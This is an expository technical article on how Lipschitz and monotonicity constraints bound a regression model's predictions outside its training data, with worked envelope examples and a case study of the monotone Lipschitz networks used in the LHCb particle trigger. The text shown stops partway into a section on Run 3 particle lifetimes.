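# Lipschitz and monotonicity constraints outside the training data: when they give guarantees and when they mislead

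## What a limit on slope or direction tells you outside the data

A Lipschitz constraint limits how fast a model's output can change as its inputs change. A monotonicity constraint fixes the direction of change, so that when a chosen input rises and all others stay fixed, the output never falls (or, in the mirrored version, never rises). Statisticians and engineers impose one or both because the properties hold for every input, including inputs unlike anything in the data. For example, a lender can constrain its credit model so that paying off a debt never lowers a score. This doesn't guarantee that the score is accurate for an applicant unlike all the earlier ones, because accuracy depends on how credit risk actually behaves.

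The setting is regression, the estimation of a numerical outcome from inputs. The *target function* f gives the true expected outcome for each input x. An analyst fits a model $\hat f$ to n examples, each an input $x_i$ with an observed outcome $y_i$, which is $f(x_i)$ plus noise. The region that the example inputs came from is the *training support*, and prediction outside it is *extrapolation*. *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (Pfister and Bühlmann, 2024) gives the example of applying the results of a drug trial in adults to infants. Extrapolation is a severe form of *distribution shift*, which is any difference between the distribution of inputs in training and in use. A milder shift changes only how often familiar inputs appear.

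The *Lipschitz constant* of a function is the smallest number L for which

$$|f(x)-f(x')| \le L\,d(x,x') \quad \text{for all } x, x',$$

where d is a distance between inputs. With a single input, L is the steepest slope anywhere on the curve. The function may have kinks, but a function that jumps has no finite L. The distance deserves more attention than it usually gets. If one input is age in years and another is income in dollars, somebody has to decide how many dollars count as far as one year, and L means nothing until they have.

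A function is increasing in a chosen set of inputs if $f(x) \le f(x')$ whenever x′ is at least as large as x in each chosen input and equal to x in the rest. This definition doesn't use distance, so rescaling income from dollars to thousands of dollars doesn't affect whether a function satisfies it. However, monotonicity alone only constrains pairs of points that the ordering can compare, and most pairs can't be compared when there are many inputs. If a function is increasing in all d inputs and two random points have independent coordinates, the chance that one point is at least as large as the other in every coordinate is $2^{1-d}$, which is 1 in 512 for ten inputs.

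### What the data leave open

Two target functions that agree on the training support but differ outside it produce the same training data, so no learning procedure can tell them apart, however much data it has. Some assumption is necessary inside the support as well. Gottlieb, Kontorovich and Krauthgamer (2018) note in *Efficient Regression in Metric Spaces via Approximate Lipschitz Extension* that, by a simple argument, functions that oscillate arbitrarily cannot be learned, and they give this as the reason a Lipschitz condition is so commonly assumed. Inside the support, the assumption matters less as data accumulate, because it only has to bridge the shrinking gaps between neighbouring examples, whereas more data from the same support do not close the gap to points outside it.

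An unconstrained model still makes predictions outside the training data, and the form of the model largely determines what they are. A decision tree divides the input space into cells and predicts the average outcome in each. The outermost cells have no outer boundary, so the prediction in each stays constant however far the input is from the data.

Neural networks built from ReLU units (which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged) extrapolate roughly in a straight line. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports experiments in which such networks were trained on nonlinear functions and straight lines were then fitted to their predictions along directions leading out of the training range. The lines accounted for more than 99% of the variation every time. ReLU networks consist of finitely many linear pieces, so they must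 eventually become linear, but in these experiments they did so almost immediately outside the training range. The paper also proves a rate of convergence to linearity for two-layer networks in an idealized regime of infinite width and very small training steps, and reports the same behaviour in experiments across depths, widths and learning rates.

*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) fits networks to x² on the interval from −3 to 3. The slope at the right-hand edge is about 6, so a ReLU network continues along roughly 6x − 9 and reaches 27 at x = 6, where the true value is 36. The error grows without limit from there. A network of sigmoid units, which level off at both ends, flattens instead. In the paper's run, its two tails settled near 20 and 23, levels unrelated to the value of 9 at the edge of the data. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in language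 models, gave straight lines on both sides.

Rocha and colleagues note that the straight-line account applies only to networks with unbounded outputs and no normalization layers, typically with few inputs. Kang and colleagues found that when inputs are high-dimensional, such as images, a network's predictions tend to move towards a constant as the inputs become less like the training data. That constant is close to the best single guess for the training data. Rocha and colleagues consider this in some respects more dangerous, because a plausible middling number arouses less suspicion than an extreme one.

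Each of these extrapolation patterns is right for some target. A ReLU network trained on |x| over an interval containing the kink extrapolates with almost no error. Xu and colleagues prove that very wide ReLU networks recover a linear target everywhere, provided the training inputs cover every direction from the origin. When they restricted some inputs to positive values, the same networks extrapolated the same linear target badly. So an unconstrained model also has a built-in assumption about the region outside the data, but nobody chose it. A Lipschitz or monotonicity constraint makes the assumption explicit, in a form that a doctor or a physicist can dispute.

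### Behaviour and error

If a model has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and outputs 1.2 at x = 2, its output at x = 4 must lie between −0.8 and 3.2. This follows from how the model is built, so it holds whatever is true of the world. A proved statement like this about what a model will output is a *guarantee on behaviour*. Designers can get such guarantees for neural networks without later testing by restricting the weights and architecture.

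A *guarantee on error* is a proved limit on $|\hat f(x) - f(x)|$, the gap between the model and the target function. No property of the model can supply that alone, because outside the support f could be anything. Someone has to assume something about f. If the assumption is that f also has a Lipschitz constant, L, the guarantee takes two lines. Write $\hat L$ for the model's constant and pick any training point $x_i$. By the triangle inequality,

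$$|\hat f(x)-f(x)| \le |\hat f(x)-\hat f(x_i)| + |\hat f(x_i)-f(x_i)| + |f(x_i)-f(x)|$$

$$\le |\hat f(x_i)-f(x_i)| + (\hat L + L)\,d(x,x_i).$$

The error at a new point is at most the error at a training point plus the sum of the two constants times the distance between the points. This bound holds for every training point, so the analyst can use whichever point makes it smallest, and the nearest one is the natural choice.

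$\hat L$ is a property of the model, but L is an assumption about the world, and if that assumption is false, the inequality may be false too. An ordinary unconstrained ReLU network also has a finite $\hat L$, but it can be so large that the bound, while true, is too loose to be useful.

Lowering $\hat L$ shrinks the distance term but can increase the first term, the error at the training point. For example, a constant model has $\hat L = 0$ but fits badly. The first term is the gap to the target function $f$, not to the observed $y_i$. A model that passes through every noisy observation therefore has zero measured error at the training points but still misses $f$ there by the size of the noise.

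Hong and Kratsios (2024), in *Bridging the Gap Between Approximation and Learning*, prove a similar bound. For a target with Lipschitz constant L, there is a ReLU network with a constant no larger than L whose error at any point outside the unit cube is at most L times the distance to the cube, plus a small approximation error. The distance is multiplied by only one L, instead of the two in the general inequality, because the network can keep its boundary value outside the cube. Its slope there is then zero, so only the target's slope adds to the error.

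Their main theorem shows that ReLU networks whose Lipschitz constant never exceeds that of the target can still approximate the target on the cube to any desired accuracy. So if L is right, the limit on slope need not reduce accuracy inside the support. The theorem is about which networks exist, though, and gives little indication of which ones training will find. The number of parameters in the construction also grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

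Related bounds use the distance between two input distributions instead of the distance between two points. They also require a Lipschitz constant for the target function.

### The envelope

The same assumption on f also yields something that involves no model. For each training point, f(x) can be at most L times the distance above $f(x_i)$, and at most that far below it. All these limits hold at once, so the tightest ones count:

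$$\max_i\,\big[f(x_i) - L\,d(x,x_i)\big] \;\le\; f(x) \;\le\; \min_i\,\big[f(x_i) + L\,d(x,x_i)\big].$$

The lower and upper bounds form the *envelope*, the lowest and highest values that the target function f can take at x given the data and the assumption. No narrower range is guaranteed to contain f(x), because either bound could itself be the true f. The upper bound is a minimum of functions with Lipschitz constant L, so it also has constant L, and it passes through every data point. The same holds for the lower bound. E. J. McShane and Hassler Whitney both published the construction in 1934, as a way of extending a function from part of a space to all of it without making it any steeper.

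If f is also increasing in every input, the envelope tightens. Beliakov (2026), in *Fitting scattered data with optional monotonicity constraints on GPU*, describes the method, which goes back to papers Beliakov published in 2005 and 2006. Write $(v)_+$ for the vector v with its negative entries set to zero. Then

$$\max_i\,\big[f(x_i) - L\,\|(x_i-x)_+\|\big] \;\le\; f(x) \;\le\; \min_i\,\big[f(x_i) + L\,\|(x-x_i)_+\|\big].$$

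For the upper bound, let z be the point that takes the larger of x and $x_i$ in each coordinate. Since z is at least as large as x in every coordinate, $f(x) \le f(z)$. Since $z - x_i = (x-x_i)_+$, the slope limit gives $f(z) \le f(x_i) + L\|(x-x_i)_+\|$. The lower bound follows in the same way from the smaller of the two coordinates, and uses the distance $\|(x_i-x)_+\|$. (Beliakov's text prints only the distance for the upper bound.) When f is increasing in only some inputs, the positive part applies to the differences in those inputs, and the other differences are unchanged.

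Monotonicity tightens the upper limit because inputs that decrease no longer add to it. If every input is lower than at $x_i$, f cannot be higher than $f(x_i)$, so that value is the upper limit at any distance.

With several inputs, the two assumptions can also conflict even when the data are consistent with each one separately. Suppose L = 1, f(0, 0) = 1 and f(1, −0.1) = 0. The two points are slightly more than 1 apart, so the data satisfy the slope limit. They also satisfy monotonicity, because neither point is at least as large as the other in both coordinates. But an increasing f must be at least 1 at (1, 0), since that point dominates (0, 0), while the slope limit requires f to be at most 0.1 there, since (1, 0) is only 0.1 away from (1, −0.1).

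No increasing function with L = 1 fits these data. *Order-Preserving Extensions of Hadamard Space-Valued Lipschitz Maps* (2026) cites a theorem by Ok that an increasing function with a given Lipschitz constant always extends to the whole space exactly when the ordering is "radial", a condition relating order to distance. The usual ordering of the plane does not meet this condition. The analyst should check that $f(x_i) - f(x_j) \le L\|(x_i-x_j)_+\|$ for every pair, which is stricter than checking slopes and directions separately.

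An envelope gives a range, but most users want a single number, so *Lipschitz interpolation* predicts the midpoint. Its error is at most half the envelope's width, and this half-width is never more than L times the distance to the nearest training point. Beliakov notes that no other rule has a smaller worst-case error. Control engineers like the method because its error limits are deterministic, whereas those of a Gaussian process, the usual alternative, are probabilistic.

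When outcomes are noisy, the limits need a correction. For noise that never exceeds a known size, *Lipschitz Interpolation* (Huang, Roberts and Calliess, 2023) replaces $f(x_i)$ with the observed $y_i$ and widens the envelope by that size on each side. The paper's proof that the midpoint converges to the target requires training inputs that eventually fill the whole input space, so it does not cover inputs that stay far from the data.

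### Three points and a peak

Suppose an analyst knows f(0) = 0, f(1) = 0.8 and f(2) = 1.2 without noise, takes L = 1, and wants f(4).

The three points give upper limits of 0 + 4 = 4, 0.8 + 3 = 3.8 and 1.2 + 2 = 3.2, and lower limits of 0 − 4 = −4, 0.8 − 3 = −2.2 and 1.2 − 2 = −0.8. The smallest upper limit and the largest lower limit place f(4) in [−0.8, 3.2], which is a wide range for a point two steps past the last observation.

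If f is increasing, f(4) cannot be below f(2) = 1.2, so the interval becomes [1.2, 3.2]. The upper bound still comes from the Lipschitz limit, without which f(4) could be any value from 1.2 upwards. If f is also concave, meaning that its slope never increases (diminishing returns, in economics), it can rise no faster after x = 2 than it did on average between x = 1 and x = 2. That average slope was 0.4, so f(4) is at most 1.2 + 2 × 0.4 = 2.0, and the interval narrows to [1.2, 2.0].

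A tree that continued flat from the last point would predict 1.2, the lower end of this last interval, and a network that continued the last slope would predict 2.0, the upper end.

Now suppose the true f rises along the curve x − 0.2x², which passes through all three points, to a maximum of 1.25 at x = 2.5, and then falls to 0.5 at x = 4. Such a function can satisfy L = 1 and even be concave over the whole range. Only the assumption that f is increasing is false, and all the analyst's observations are consistent with that assumption.

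| Assumed about f | Interval for f(4) | Midpoint | Largest error if the assumptions hold | Actual error when f(4) = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | −0.8 to 3.2 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| L = 1, increasing | 1.2 to 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| L = 1, increasing, concave | 1.2 to 2.0 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.1 |

Of the three envelopes, only the plain Lipschitz one contains the true value. The tightest has the highest ratio of actual to stated error. All three rows show a perfect fit to the data, so the analyst can't detect these errors from the fit.

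The second row has a less obvious problem. Past the last data point, the midpoint of the Lipschitz envelope stays at 1.2 whatever the value of L, because the upper and lower limits move away from 1.2 at the same rate. With monotonicity added, the midpoint rises with a slope of half L, so an analyst who doubles L to be safe also doubles the slope of the prediction. With L = 2, the predicted value of f(4) would be 3.2 instead of 2.2.

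Beliakov warns that requiring monotonicity over the whole range can be too strong, giving x² between −1 and 1 as an example. The paper's software lets users impose it on only part of the range. In the example here, an analyst who suspected a peak could require f to increase up to x = 2 and assume only L = 1 beyond. But then the interval at x = 4 is [−0.8, 3.2] again, because the narrowing came entirely from assuming that f increases where there is no data.

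### Where L comes from

Everything above assumes that L is known. The obvious way to estimate it is to compute the slope between every pair of training points and take the largest, which Beliakov's software can do. For the three points, the slopes are 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6, so the estimate is 0.8.

This number is a lower limit on the true constant. Any proposed L below 0.8 is wrong, because two observations differ by more than it allows. But the data cannot establish that any L is large enough. Adding a narrow spike between two observations, 0.1 high and 0.001 wide on each side, to a function that fits the data raises its slope there to about 100 without changing its value at any observation. In the example, the estimate is too low even within the sampled range, because x − 0.2x² has a slope of 1 at x = 0.

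Keslin (2026) explains in *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* that nobody can estimate an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant without sampling every input, because the constant is a supremum over the entire input space. Keslin instead constructs a lower confidence bound for noisy simulations. A statistical test rejects a candidate constant if every function that respects it lies too far from the sample averages, and the bound is the smallest candidate that the test does not reject. Some test like this is necessary with noise, because raw pairwise slopes can then overestimate the constant as well as underestimate it. For example, two observations 0.01 apart whose noise differs by 0.2 show a slope of 20 even if the target is flat.

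Keslin proves that the test eventually rejects every candidate below the true Lipschitz constant as the number of sampled inputs grows. This result applies only to the region the samples cover. If all the samples come from the training support, the bound converges to the steepest slope within that support, but extrapolation depends on the slope outside it.

Likewise, a single pair of noise-free observations in the wrong order refutes monotonicity, but observations can't establish that it holds for the next unit of input, however many pairs are in the right order.

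So a trustworthy L has to come from outside the data. Sometimes it can be calculated from known physics. For example, a two-kilowatt kettle cannot warm a litre of water by more than about half a degree per second, which follows from the kettle's power and the heat capacity of water. Where no such argument exists, the only protection is a generous L, which loosens the bounds. Raising L from 1 to 3 in the example widens the interval at x = 4 from [−0.8, 3.2] to [−4.8, 7.2]. Huang and colleagues state that their method's worst-case guarantees are available when the chosen L exceeds the target's true constant. They also prove that a variant that estimates L from the data converges, but that result concerns unlimited data and gives no guarantee for any particular sample.

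### Letting the inside set the limits

Pfister and Bühlmann estimate the limits on the target's derivatives from the data instead of asking the analyst for a number. To do this, they assume that, in each direction separately, the derivatives outside the support are no more extreme than those inside it.

The simplest version of the assumption is that the slope of f in each direction stays within the range it has on the support. Then, for each point $x_0$ of the support, f(x) is at least $f(x_0)$ plus the smallest slope in the direction from $x_0$ to x times the distance between them, and at most $f(x_0)$ plus the largest slope in that direction times the same distance. The highest of the lower limits and the lowest of the upper limits form the interval for f(x). This is the same envelope as before, but with a separate range of slopes for each direction instead of the single constant L.

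These bounds use the range of slopes that f has on the support in each direction. If f rises everywhere on the support, the smallest slope is positive, so the bounds rise too and monotonicity needs no separate constraint. If f does not depend on some input there, the slope range in that direction is zero to zero, and moving a long way along it does not widen the bounds. With a single Lipschitz constant L, the bounds widen at the same rate in every direction.

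Pfister and Bühlmann ran simulations in which the assumption was true by design and half the test points lay outside the support. They ranked the points by the width of the interval and, for comparison, by the distance to the nearest observation. Distance could only separate points inside the support from those outside, while width also identified some outside points where prediction was still accurate. Starting with the narrowest intervals, about three quarters of all points could therefore be accepted before the error began to rise.

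A more elaborate version carries the slope at $x_0$ forward and limits the second derivative, the rate at which the slope changes. If the analyst in the example has seen the whole curve x − 0.2x² from 0 to 2, the observed slope falls from 1 to 0.2, so the first version puts f(4) between 1.2 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.6 and 1.2 + 2 × 1 = 3.2. The second derivative is −0.4 throughout, so the second version allows only 0.8. These answers don't overlap, and neither includes the true value of 0.5, because the curve bends down slightly more sharply after its peak than anywhere before it.

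The first version also excludes any curve that keeps flattening, as many dose and spending curves do, because a slope below the smallest observed counts as extreme.

To see how often the assumption holds in practice, Pfister and Bühlmann tried the bounds on two real datasets. One task was to predict the dry mass of a tree's foliage from the area of its crown, and the other was to predict the age of abalone (a shellfish) from sex and body measurements. They built prediction intervals meant to contain the true outcome 80% of the time, using quantile forests and quantile neural networks, each with and without conformal calibration, a correction that makes the coverage right on average for new cases from the same distribution. They split each dataset into eight parts and tested on each part after training on the other seven. They did this with random parts and also with parts cut in order of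 crown area or shell length. In the ordered split, each test part covered a range of sizes missing from training.

The standard intervals had about the right coverage when the parts were random, but some covered far too little when the parts were ordered, even with the conformal correction. The intervals that used the extrapolation bounds avoided this shortfall. Pfister and Bühlmann then sorted the test cases by how much extrapolation each one involved. The two kinds of interval performed alike in cases with little extrapolation. In cases with the most, the standard intervals covered too little, while those that used the bounds kept their coverage or became too wide.

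This is decent evidence that assuming moderate derivatives works better than letting the shape of a forest or a network determine the prediction, but the test was fairly easy. When the missing part is one of the middle six, the training data lie on both sides of the gap. Only the two end parts require prediction beyond the training data, and even those cover ranges where somebody had already measured trees and shellfish. Pfister and Bühlmann call the condition "uncheckable", which is true for a tree larger than any in the dataset.

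## The LHCb particle trigger: a network built to be monotone and Lipschitz

LHCb is an experiment at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), the proton accelerator at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. It mainly studies particles that contain a beauty or charm quark. About 30 million times a second, bunches of protons cross inside its detector and collide. This produces too much data to store, so software called the trigger decides in real time which crossings to keep. Delaney, Schulte and colleagues (2023) stress in *Applications of Lipschitz neural networks to the Run 3 LHCb trigger system* that data the trigger discards cannot be recovered.

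The developers train the trigger on simulated collisions and run it on real ones. The simulation is imperfect, the detector's calibration drifts, and the experiment is partly meant to find particles that nobody has simulated. The trigger therefore has to extrapolate beyond its training data. In *Robust and Provably Monotonic Networks*, Kitouni, Nolte and Williams (2021) designed a neural network for the trigger that satisfies Lipschitz and monotonicity constraints for every input. LHCb adopted the network for Run 3, the data-taking period from 2022 to June 2026.

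### What the network scores

The trigger has two stages. The first, HLT1, runs on about 500 graphics processors and receives 40 terabits of data a second (vom Bruch 2025, *The upgraded LHCb trigger system*). It passes about one million crossings a second to the second stage, HLT2, which runs on ordinary processors. HLT2 reconstructs these crossings in full and keeps about 100,000 a second.

Beauty and charm particles typically travel about a centimetre before they decay, so the tracks of their decay products meet at a point some way from the collision. HLT1 looks for pairs of tracks that seem to meet at such a point, called a decay vertex. For each candidate pair, the network of Kitouni and colleagues computes a score from four inputs:

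- the summed transverse momentum of the two particles, which is their momentum at right angles to the beam;
- a measure, written $\chi^2_{IP}$, of how badly a track fits an origin in the collision itself, taken for whichever of the two tracks fits better;
- the quality of the fit that places both tracks at a common vertex;
- the distance from the collision to the vertex, relative to the precision of the measurement.

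The trigger keeps candidates that score above a threshold. The bandwidth available for HLT1's output determines that threshold. If the network gives high scores to more background, the threshold has to rise, and the trigger rejects some real decays.

### Building the network

The construction starts with a network g that satisfies

$$|g(x)-g(x')| \le \lambda \,\|x-x'\|_1 \quad \text{for all } x, x'.$$

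This is a Lipschitz condition with distance measured by the 1-norm, the sum of the absolute differences between the inputs. The designer chooses λ. With this distance, the condition amounts to keeping the slope of g in each input between −λ and λ, whatever the slopes in the others.

To enforce the condition, Kitouni and colleagues limit the weights in each layer. A layer multiplies its incoming values by weights and adds up the results. The total change in its outputs is at most the total change in its inputs times the largest sum of absolute weights leaving any one unit. Keeping this sum at or below $\lambda^{1/m}$ in each of a network's m layers is enough, because the layers' limits multiply to λ. With λ = 2 and three layers, the limit is about 1.26. At every training step, if the absolute weights leaving a unit add up to more than the limit, the algorithm scales them down. An older method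 divides the whole weight matrix by its largest sum. Scaling each unit's weights separately tended to train better, because a unit that reaches its limit no longer shrinks the weights of the others.

A network needs a nonlinear step between its weighted sums, and ReLU units are a poor choice here. For example, the function |x| has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at the kink, so it is within the limit λ = 1. Two ReLU units can produce it as max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0), but the absolute weights on x then add up to 2, which exceeds the limit. Halving those weights meets the limit but gives only |x|/2. Todd Huster and colleagues showed in 2018 that ReLU networks with this kind of limit on their layers cannot fit |x|.

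Kitouni and colleagues instead use GroupSort, an activation that Cem Anil, James Lucas and Roger Grosse proposed. It divides a layer's values into groups and sorts each group. Sorting rearranges values without shrinking them, so the network can reach its slope limit. In the example, the layer computes x/2 and −x/2, and sorting turns these into −|x|/2 and |x|/2. Subtracting the smaller from the larger gives |x|, and no unit's outgoing weights total more than 1 in absolute value.

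The last step adds a straight line in each input that should be monotone. If I is the set of those inputs, the final model is

$$f(x) = g(x) + \lambda \sum_{i \in I} x_i .$$

(Here f is the model, following the paper's notation, and not the target function.) The slope of g in input i is at least −λ, and the added term contributes exactly λ, so

$$0 \;\le\; \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = \frac{\partial g}{\partial x_i} + \lambda \;\le\; 2\lambda \quad \text{for every } i \in I .$$

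At the kinks, where the slope doesn't exist, the same limits follow directly from the Lipschitz condition.

Suppose λ = 1 and one monotone input moves two units past the last training example while the others stay fixed. The output then rises by between 0 and 4. If an input outside I moves the same distance instead, the output can change by up to 2 in either direction. These bounds are guaranteed at any distance from the data, but they are wide. The exact rise between 0 and 4 depends on the weights that training happened to produce, because no example constrains the model there.

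The slope in each monotone input is at most 2λ, so an analyst who believes that the target's slope never exceeds L should set λ = L/2. This limits the slope in the other inputs to L/2, which may be too low, but rescaling an input changes its limit without affecting the others.

This design also makes it important that g can reach its slope limit, λ, because f is flat in a monotone input only where g falls at exactly that rate. If g could never fall that steeply, f would rise everywhere in that input, even where the data are flat.

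### Why the 1-norm

Kitouni and colleagues write that the construction works only with the 1-norm, as do Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023) in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*. This is too strong as a claim about monotonicity. If g has Lipschitz constant λ in the ordinary Euclidean distance, its slope in each input still lies between −λ and λ, so adding the straight lines still makes f increasing. However, with the Euclidean distance the model can represent a narrower range of increasing functions.

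With two monotone inputs, the 1-norm condition lets the slopes of g take any pair of values in a square of side 2λ centred on zero. Adding the linear terms shifts the square, so each slope of f can range from 0 to 2λ independently of the other. The Euclidean condition allows only the disc inscribed in the square. After the shift, if f is flat in one input, its slope in the other must be exactly λ, so f cannot level off in every direction. The disc covers 79% of the square, and this share falls as the number of inputs grows. With four monotone inputs, the corresponding ball fills only 31% of the slope combinations that the 1-norm condition allows.

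### What the network can fit

To represent every increasing function with slopes up to 2λ, the construction needs a g that can approximate every function within its own limit. Anil, Lucas and Grosse proved this for GroupSort networks under a slightly different weight limit, which caps each weight individually in the first layer and the total absolute weight *entering* each unit in later layers. The trigger study capped the weight *leaving* each unit. Nolte and colleagues had no proof for that scheme, but they reported that they had yet to find a function that a deep enough network could not approximate well. They also trained Lipschitz networks of this family, with 1,024 units per layer, to reproduce random labels on standard image datasets with 100% training accuracy, so lack of capacity is not an obvious problem. But these results are for networks that can be made as large as necessary,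 and the trigger's network had to be tiny.

Later designs address other weaknesses. Kinoshita and Toyoizumi (2024), in *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization*, object that layer-by-layer limits are usually loose, because the layers seldom all reach their limits at once. In their test, a network using spectral normalization, another layer-by-layer method, could fit the line y = 50x only when its nominal limit was about 100. Their own bi-Lipschitz network, which directly sets both a minimum and a maximum rate of change, fit the line with a limit of 50, though it has to solve an optimization problem for each prediction. Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks*, apply monotonicity to a network with a learnable curve on every connection. A curve rises if its coefficients are in ascending order, so the design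 sets each coefficient to the previous one plus an exponential, which is always positive. Accuracy on standard benchmarks was similar to that of other monotone networks. The design offers less for extrapolation, because Krasnov and colleagues define monotonicity only for inputs scaled to between −1 and 1, and the slope has no preset maximum.

### Scores and decisions

A Lipschitz constraint limits how quickly the score can change, but the trigger acts only on whether the score passes the threshold. Kitouni and colleagues point out that dividing a classifier by its Lipschitz constant produces another with constant 1 and the same decision boundary, so a small λ doesn't rule out any boundary in principle. In practice, it affects the boundary through the training loss. The usual loss, cross-entropy, rewards confident scores, and a network with a limited slope can't give confident scores on both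 sides of a finely detailed boundary, so training tends to lose the detail.

The limit guarantees that if a single candidate's score is s above the threshold, errors in its inputs that add up to less than s/(2λ) cannot reverse the decision to keep it. For candidates that only just pass, this guarantee covers only very small errors.

### Inputs that move together

The monotonicity guarantee covers a change in one input while all the others stay fixed. Kitouni and colleagues warn about an extreme case in which the training data contain no such change. Suppose $x_2 = -x_1$ in every training example, and the analyst requires the output to increase in both inputs. The two linear terms added to the network's output then cancel on every example. Raising $x_1$ always lowers $x_2$, so the constraint doesn't order the predictions for any two examples.

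For instance, f = 0.2$x_1$ + $x_2$ increases in both inputs. Along the data, where $x_2$ = −$x_1$, it equals −0.8$x_1$, so it falls as $x_1$ rises. An analyst who read the constraint as "more $x_1$ means a higher output" would be wrong about every pair of examples. Kitouni and colleagues call the problem ill posed and say the architecture produces unwanted results unless λ is zero for both inputs.

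Inputs that are exact opposites are easy to spot and remove. Partial correlations are more common and cause a milder form of the same problem. When a particle lives longer before decaying, several of the trigger's inputs change at once, which mattered in Run 3.

### A constraint that contradicts the data

Kitouni and colleagues first checked the network on toy problems, then tested it on simulated LHCb collisions. Besides real beauty and charm decays, the simulation contains three main kinds of background. In the first, both particles come straight from the collision and only measurement error makes them appear displaced, so displacement and momentum are both small. In the second, a particle hits detector material and creates new particles there. These can start even further from the collision than the products of real decays, but they have less transverse momentum. In the third, the software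 has pieced together at least one false track from unrelated signals. A straight line is the simplest path through the detector and corresponds to the highest possible momentum, so candidates with false tracks can have very large transverse momentum.

As a result, candidates with extreme displacement or momentum are more often background than signal. An unconstrained network trained on these data gave candidates lower scores as their displacement became very large. An accurate classifier should do this, because few beauty or charm particles live longer than about ten picoseconds (trillionths of a second). Rejecting the most displaced candidates therefore maximizes the total number of real decays kept.

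The physicists nevertheless required the score to increase with both displacement and transverse momentum. Many measurements depend on the longest-lived beauty and charm particles, which are rare in any sample. Several proposed explanations of dark matter also predict new particles that would look like heavy beauty or charm particles with longer lifetimes, and the unconstrained network would have rejected them.

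To make the effect visible, Kitouni and colleagues trained three models on two inputs, summed transverse momentum and $\chi^2_{IP}$. The models were the unconstrained network, their own network, and boosted trees with a standard option that makes them monotone. Boosted trees add up the outputs of many small decision trees. Efficiency here means the fraction of real decays that the model keeps.

| Model | Efficiency for long-lived particles | Efficiency over all lifetimes | Decision boundary |
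|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained network | Falls as lifetime increases | Highest | Excludes extreme displacement |
| Monotone boosted trees | Nearly uniform above a few picoseconds | A few percent lower | Monotone but jagged |
| Monotone Lipschitz network | Nearly uniform above a few picoseconds | A few percent lower | Monotone and smooth |

Monotonicity alone therefore fixed the lifetime problem, and ordinary boosted trees could be made monotone. The Lipschitz network's advantage over the trees was smoothness. A jagged boundary makes the efficiency jump at particular momenta. A physicist measuring how many particles are produced at each momentum has to correct for the efficiency, which is difficult if the jumps fall inside the measurement's intervals.

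The full model used all four inputs and three layers of width 20, with λ = 2. Kitouni and colleagues compared its efficiency with that of the unconstrained network on 24 beauty decays and 17 charm decays, at the output rate expected for Run 3, and found only a small loss. About 1,000 training runs from different random starting points differed by around 0.1%. On the trigger's graphics processors, the network ran four times as fast as the boosted trees that had been the baseline for Run 3. Those trees derived from the Run 2 model, so this speed comparison does not involve the monotone trees in the table.

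### A reason that is not a fact

A monotonicity constraint is usually justified by a claim about the target function, such as that higher income lowers the risk of default. Here the target function, taken as the probability that a candidate is a real beauty or charm decay in the simulated data, falls at extreme displacement. The designers knew the constrained model would be wrong there, but they chose the constraint because they wanted the trigger to keep highly displaced candidates.

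The designers expected the constraint to lower accuracy on held-out simulated collisions, so that result doesn't refute it. The relevant objections are that long-lived candidates are not worth keeping or that too much accuracy is lost. Kitouni and colleagues also give a reason to distrust the simulation on this point. The training data include uninteresting outliers, which are caused by known imperfections of the detector and labelled "background", but not the interesting ones, because nobody can list all those that might exist. Partly because of this gap, a model trained on the data learns to treat outliers as background.

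This kind of reasoning suits the trigger because wrongly discarding a collision is much worse than wrongly keeping one. Physicists can remove background from stored data later, with better reconstruction and more time, but they can't recover a discarded collision. The same constraint would be hard to defend if someone used the score to estimate probability, because a very displaced candidate with a high score may well be a fragment from a collision with a piece of metal.

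Monotonicity also makes the trigger accept some background. If the trigger accepts an ordinary beauty decay, it must by definition accept every candidate with the same vertex quality and larger values of the constrained inputs. Some of these candidates are vertices from detector material and false tracks. Simple cuts before the network remove much of the background, but the rest takes up bandwidth, so the threshold rises and some short-lived decays are lost.

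Kitouni and colleagues argue that the true loss is likely to be negligible, because the loss they found was small even on the unrealistic assumption that the training data were perfect. That doesn't quite follow, because if the real detector produces more displaced background than the simulation, the loss from accepting the region is larger than the study suggests. The benefit is also only partly measurable, since researchers can check the efficiency for long-lived beauty particles but not the number of undiscovered particles that a different trigger would have lost.

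### The constraint in HLT2

LHCb also used monotone Lipschitz networks in HLT2, for triggers that look for beauty decays with two or three reconstructed tracks. Delaney and colleagues gave these networks four hidden layers and more inputs. The two-track network has nine inputs and is monotone in four of them: three measures of transverse momentum and the smaller of the tracks' $\chi^2_{IP}$ values. It is not constrained to be monotone in the distance from collision to vertex. Delaney and colleagues describe the selection as conservative, meant to avoid unwanted biases in efficiency.

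The designers took the detector's expected resolution into account when choosing λ, so that the score would not vary significantly when the inputs moved within their measurement error. The previous section's problem, that no finite sample can show a Lipschitz constant to be large enough, doesn't arise in the same way here. The designers were deciding how much the score should respond to measurement error, whose size they roughly knew, rather than trying to bound the slope of an unknown target.

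Delaney and colleagues also clip each input at five standard deviations from its mean, replacing anything further out with the value at the limit. Beyond the limit, the score has zero slope in that input, the lowest that monotonicity allows. A particle with an extremely large $\chi^2_{IP}$ gets the same score as one at the limit, if the other inputs are equal. This is enough for a trigger, since a candidate only has to pass the threshold.

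Delaney and colleagues tested the two-track network on a beauty decay that was absent from the training data. They compared it with an unconstrained network of the same size, at thresholds that kept 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the decays overall. The monotone network kept more of the highly displaced decays and did about as well elsewhere. Its efficiency still fell at the very largest displacements, because the inputs without a constraint can look much more like background there, and nothing prevents the network from lowering the score in response.

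### Run 3 and the missing lifetime

The drop became a practical problem in Run 3. In *Decorrelation of neural networks from particle lifetimes*, Albrecht, Bertolin and colleagues (2026) trace this to the rise in visible proton collisions per crossing at LHCb, from an average of 1.1 in Runs 1 and 2 to 5.3 in Run 3. When several collisions occur close together, the reconstruction software sometimes attaches a track from one to a vertex from another. The resulting candidate seems to have travelled a long way, so its apparent lifetime is long.

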